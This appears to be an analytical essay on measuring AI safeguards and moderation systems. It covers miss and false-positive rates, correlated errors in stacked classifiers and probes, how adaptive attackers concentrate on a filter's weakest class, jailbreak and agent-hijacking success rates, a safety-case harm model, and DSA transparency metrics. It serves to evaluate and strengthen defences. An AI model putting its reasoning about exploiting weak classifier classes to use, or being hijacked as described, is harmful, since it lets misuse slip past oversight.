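| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either can block, independent errors | 1% | about 2% |
| Either can block, same errors | 10% | 1% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 19% | 0.01% |
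| Both must agree, same errors | 10% | 1% |

Auto mode's two-stage classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it. On the curated overeager actions, the first stage misses 6.6% and the full classifier misses 17%, so the second stage must approve about 11% of the dangerous actions that reach it. Multiplying the two stages' miss rates would wrongly give a combined miss rate under 1%.

Anthropic's tester study shows what human review might add to auto mode. Testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, whereas they would have blocked about 16 if their errors were independent of auto mode's. If the 1,053 commands were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. A person who reviewed only the commands that auto mode classified with low confidence might pay more attention than the testers did, but would not see these 116, because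 auto mode allowed them.

Auto mode also has a probe that scans tool output for prompt injections and warns the agent. Anthropic says the probe and the classifier "compound", because an attack has to get past both. The classifier never receives the text that misled the agent, so there is good reason to expect them to share fewer errors. But Anthropic hasn't published how often attacks get past both, and the probe only warns the agent, so readers can't simply multiply the two miss rates.

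Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. One classifier is a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations, and the others are separate language models that read the text. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and a small text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The measured gain may be slightly too large, because they chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure it.

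## Whether one rate can cover attackers

Reweighting works for ordinary use as long as the mix of cases stays roughly stable. Attackers change that mix on purpose. Once an attacker learns which harmful requests a classifier misses most often, they will send more of those requests, and so will other attackers who hear about it.

Suppose a classifier misses 1% of one class of harmful request, 5% of a second and 60% of a third. If these classes make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the harmful requests in ordinary use, the overall miss rate is about 2%. This average applies only when people don't choose their requests according to what gets through. If an attacker finds the third class and sends only requests of that kind, the classifier will miss about 60% of them.

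The attacker's best option depends on how much work it takes to find a weak class. The table assumes that each attempt takes six minutes and that the attacker first has to discover how to write requests of the second or third class.

| Class | Miss rate | Hours to discover | Total hours for one success | Total hours for 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Second | 5% | 5 | 7 | 205 |
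| Third | 60% | 100 | 100 | 117 |

For an attacker with 50 hours, the class with the highest success rate within reach is the second, at 5%. For an attacker with 150 hours, it is the third, at 60%. The second class is the fastest way to get one success, but the third is the fastest way to get more than about 50. If someone publishes the method for the third class, the discovery time falls to zero and a first success takes about ten minutes.

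A developer who watches only the average may also fix the wrong weakness. Halving the miss rate in the first class would lower the average from 1.95% to 1.5%, while halving it in the third would lower the average only to 1.65%. But only the second change would affect an attacker who uses the third class. Even a complete fix for that class would only slow the attacker, who could switch to the second class and get 100 successes in 205 hours instead of 117 hours.

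### Threat models and proofs of failure

Chouldechova and colleagues hold that an attack success rate has meaning only under a stated threat model. Such a rate can still describe an adaptive attacker. For example, an evaluator can measure the share of 100 forbidden questions that one search program gets answered within 500 steps, even if the program adjusts its prompts after every response. This rate is well defined because the evaluator has fixed the method and budget, but it doesn't cover an attacker who tries a second program when the first one fails.

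A precisely defined rate can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Evaluators could measure that rate perfectly and learn nothing about safety. A less absurd example is a threat model that gives attackers ten minutes and no feedback, which would produce a clear rate for attackers whom few developers worry about.

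They also argue that some red-teaming shouldn't produce a rate. It can serve as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible and may reveal a kind that nobody had considered. Developers can often act on that alone. If a red-teamer gets an agent to email a customer's password to a stranger, the developer can start on a fix without knowing how often this would happen.

Proof that a system can fail is much less useful for choosing between systems that have all failed, as all 13 models did in the public competition that CAISI described. It also doesn't help a developer with 200 known failures decide which to fix first. Both decisions require some idea of how hard each failure is to cause and how much harm it would do.

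### Standard attack sets and public rankings

Standard attack sets are useful because most buyers can't hire a red team for every product they consider, and developers need to know whether a new version is better than the last one. A fixed set gives everyone the same test at low cost, and its threat model is at least the same for every system.

There is some evidence that the resulting rankings can be informative about stronger attacks. In FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, the random and expert-guided searches gave almost the same ranking. But that ranking covered only two models, and both searches used the same pool of techniques. A new technique may produce a different ranking.

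In CAISI's agent-hijacking tests, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. If attacks on a rival model had succeeded 20% of the time with the existing attack and 40% with the best attack developed for it, a comparison using only existing attacks would have wrongly made the rival look easier to hijack.

A ranking by average also depends on the mix of cases in the set, so a different mix can reverse the order of two classifiers. Publishing a miss rate for each class would show readers where each classifier is weakest.

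Standard attack sets are good for detecting changes and screening out weak products. They don't support a claim that a product will resist attackers who have seen the set or have time to develop new attacks.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

A third approach is to estimate how much effort an attack takes and how many people would make that effort. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could do this for an AI assistant. They do so because it is hard to use red-team results to decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also proposes safety cases for misuse, based either on a model's lack of dangerous abilities or on its safeguards.

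Clymer and colleagues build on the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. In their version, the developer first states which attackers and harms it wants to guard against, then describes the safeguards, tests them and assembles the argument. This version includes a calculation that uses red-team effort to estimate harm.

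1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. Evaluators record how many each person has completed after a given time, and grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives.
3. Evaluators add the time that account bans would cost. The red-teamers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.
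4. Evaluators combine and extrapolate the results to estimate how long it takes to evade the safeguards for any number of requests.
5. They use this extra time to adjust an attacker's chance of success.
6. They multiply by the number of attempts and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that would occur without the assistant.

An "attempt" here means a whole project, in which a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Let *P*₁(*t*) be the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t* with the unguarded assistant, and *P*₂(*t*) the chance with safeguards. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs *E* extra days to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

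*P*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*) = *P*₁(*r*/*Q*)

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but *E* days later. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the average damage from a success, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. Then

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *P*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The table gives an invented example with 100 attempts a year. Evading the safeguards takes two days for every day of useful work, so the work takes three times as long. After three months with the guarded assistant, an attacker has the same chance of success as after one month with the unguarded one.

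| Time spent | Attempts a year | Success with no assistant | With unguarded assistant | With guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 9 months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.13 | 1.40 | 0.41 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.28 successes a year and the unguarded one adds 1.27. If each success does $100 million of damage, the added harm is $28 million a year with safeguards and $127 million without them.

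Only one of the model's seven inputs, the time needed to evade the safeguards, comes from red-teaming, and even that involves extrapolation and some expert judgement about bans. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage from each success, the time attackers will spend, and the chance of success without an assistant. Tests of what the assistant can do help them estimate the other two inputs, the chance of success with the unguarded assistant and the rate of requests.

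These guesses can affect the result more than the measurement does. In the example, removing the safeguards would multiply the added harm by 4.5. If the experts' figure of 100 attempts a year should have been 10 or 1,000, the added harm with safeguards would be $2.8 million or $280 million. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that such a model is generally more useful than none. The model is most convincing for comparing two sets of safeguards under the same assumptions, because an error in the number of attempts or the damage then multiplies both results by the same factor.

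The model also relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but say developers can make all of them conservative. One is that attackers will make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded assistant. An attacker who shifts to the weakest class breaks this assumption. For harms with many possible routes, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to harmless work. If attackers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with harder ones. The result is closer to the worst case than to an average across routes, but the developer still has to justify the choice of task.

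Another assumption is that attempts are independent, which fails if one person publishes a universal jailbreak, because many attackers then need less time to evade the safeguards, all at once. Clymer and colleagues handle this by continuing the red-teaming after release and simulating a sudden collapse of the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, so a developer who has promised to respond within one month has time to act. Both periods depend on assumptions. The approach doesn't work for harm that an attacker can cause with a few requests in a few days, and the paper leaves that problem open.

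The result is a single figure that covers attackers who adapt to some extent. But it applies only to novices who follow one route to harm. The safety case relies on expert assessment for the claim that the assistant can't add much risk in any other way.

### What the law and official guidance ask for

The detailed rules of the European Union's Digital Services Act require platforms to report more than the single error rate that the Act appears to require. The largest platforms must break down their indicators of accuracy and error by official EU language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the templates that platforms have had to use since July 2025. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and explain how they calculated them. They may also describe other indicators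 listed in the template, including the miss rate and false positive rate.

Under the template's wording, platforms report these measures "for automatically removed content", but a sample of removed posts contains no misses, so recall calculated from it would always be 100%, and accuracy would equal precision. To measure recall properly, a platform also has to sample the posts it left up. Wei and colleagues had already noted that the Act doesn't specify the data or the correct labels for measuring accuracy, and the template still leaves the choice of data to the platforms.

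In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the accuracy information published so far "essentially meaningless". The Commission's templates now make precision and recall mandatory, so Davy understates what they require when writing that they did not touch the definitions of the metrics. But without a common sampling method, two platforms can fill in the same field with figures that aren't comparable.

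Public summaries still tend to feature one number. TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions later proved correct. Accuracy may not have fallen, even though the error rate appears to have tripled from 0.8% to 2.4%. The second report included removed comments for the first time, and the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

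The 97.6% measures precision, so it leaves out violating content that TikTok missed, and it would be the same whether TikTok missed another million violating items or another 100 million. If the percentages apply to all of the roughly 112 million items TikTok removed, automated systems made about 105 million decisions, of which 2.5 million were wrong.

Successful appeals give a very different error figure. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. According to Agence Europe, this was 30% of the 165 million that users contested. People are more likely to contest a decision they think is mistaken, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 24 of them wrongly, and 40 users appeal and 12 win.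 Then 30% of appeals succeed, but only 1.2% of removals are reversed and 2.4% were wrong.

Reversals can still give a useful warning. Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta wrongly removed more posts. Outsiders can't calculate how many, because not everyone whose post is wrongly removed will appeal.

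The standard template has not yet made the reports reliable. *Counting without accountability* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, found the 2024 reports hard to compare because each platform used its own categories and level of detail. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use the template and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms it studied. Even basic denominators can be doubtful. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The European Commission gives the volume of moderation decisions as an example of what readers can now easily compare, but volume does not measure how many decisions were right.

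In principle, the required breakdown by language can reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit. A scam filter might catch 95% of scams in German but only 50% in Maltese, and an EU-wide average would hide the difference because so few posts are in Maltese. Scammers could evade the filter more often by writing in Maltese, but only if they can find victims who read it.

NIST's 2026 guidance helps evaluators state whether a figure covers only a benchmark's questions or similar questions in general. Neither kind of figure covers an attacker who chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.

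### A short profile instead of one rate

An alternative is to publish a few figures, each for a different question. The table shows a possible set for the classifier in the opening example.

| Question | Result | What readers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it block harmless requests? | 0.3% on real traffic | Users, dates, sampling method and number of cases |
| What does it miss? | 1%, 5% and 60% in three classes | Definition of each class, source of the cases and number in each |
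| How much effort does an attack take? | 7 hours for one success, 117 hours for 100 | Attackers' skills, information and pay, the number of attempts, the total effort including failed searches, and any bans or monitoring |

Every reported rate should come with the version of the system, the safeguards in use, the blocking threshold, the unit, the definition of a failure and a confidence interval. The threshold should be the same throughout, or a developer could report false positives at a lenient setting and misses at a strict one. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking that the requests in a test are really harmful, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

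An attack success rate is most useful when reported at several levels of effort, such as after one, ten and 100 attempts, or after $100 and $1,000 of spending. If nobody succeeded, the evaluator should report how much effort the attackers made, because "no success in 2,000 hours by 20 experienced red-teamers" is more informative than an attack success rate of 0%.

The published results for Claude Code's auto mode would fill only part of such a profile. They include a false positive rate and miss rates for several kinds of danger, but these come from different versions. None of the results show how attackers' success rate grows with effort when they can adapt to the current version.

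One objection to profiles is that they are hard to act on. A manager has to decide whether to release a product, and a buyer has to choose between products. Someone given five figures may average them or look only at the one that supports a decision they have already made. A developer can advertise whichever figure looks best.

A company can make a yes-or-no decision without reducing its results to a single rate. For example, it could release a classifier only if it blocks fewer than 0.5% of harmless requests, misses no more than 10% of any seriously harmful class, and requires at least 500 hours of expert red-teaming for each serious success. The classifier in the table would pass the first test and fail the second, so the company would also know what to fix. The limits are judgements, and the company should set them before it sees the results so that it can't choose limits the classifier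 already meets.

Buyers can use the same profile differently. A company whose agent reads only internal files may care most about false positives and accidental harm. If the agent browses the web, where anyone can plant instructions, the effort figure matters more. Buyers comparing dozens of products can still rank them by whichever figure matters most to them.

Sometimes the profile won't show which system is better, because one blocks fewer harmless requests and another misses fewer harmful ones. Davy makes a similar point about moderation, where recall reflects users' safety and precision reflects their freedom of expression. A combined score would rank the systems, but someone would first have to decide how many wrongly deleted posts are as bad as one missed threat.
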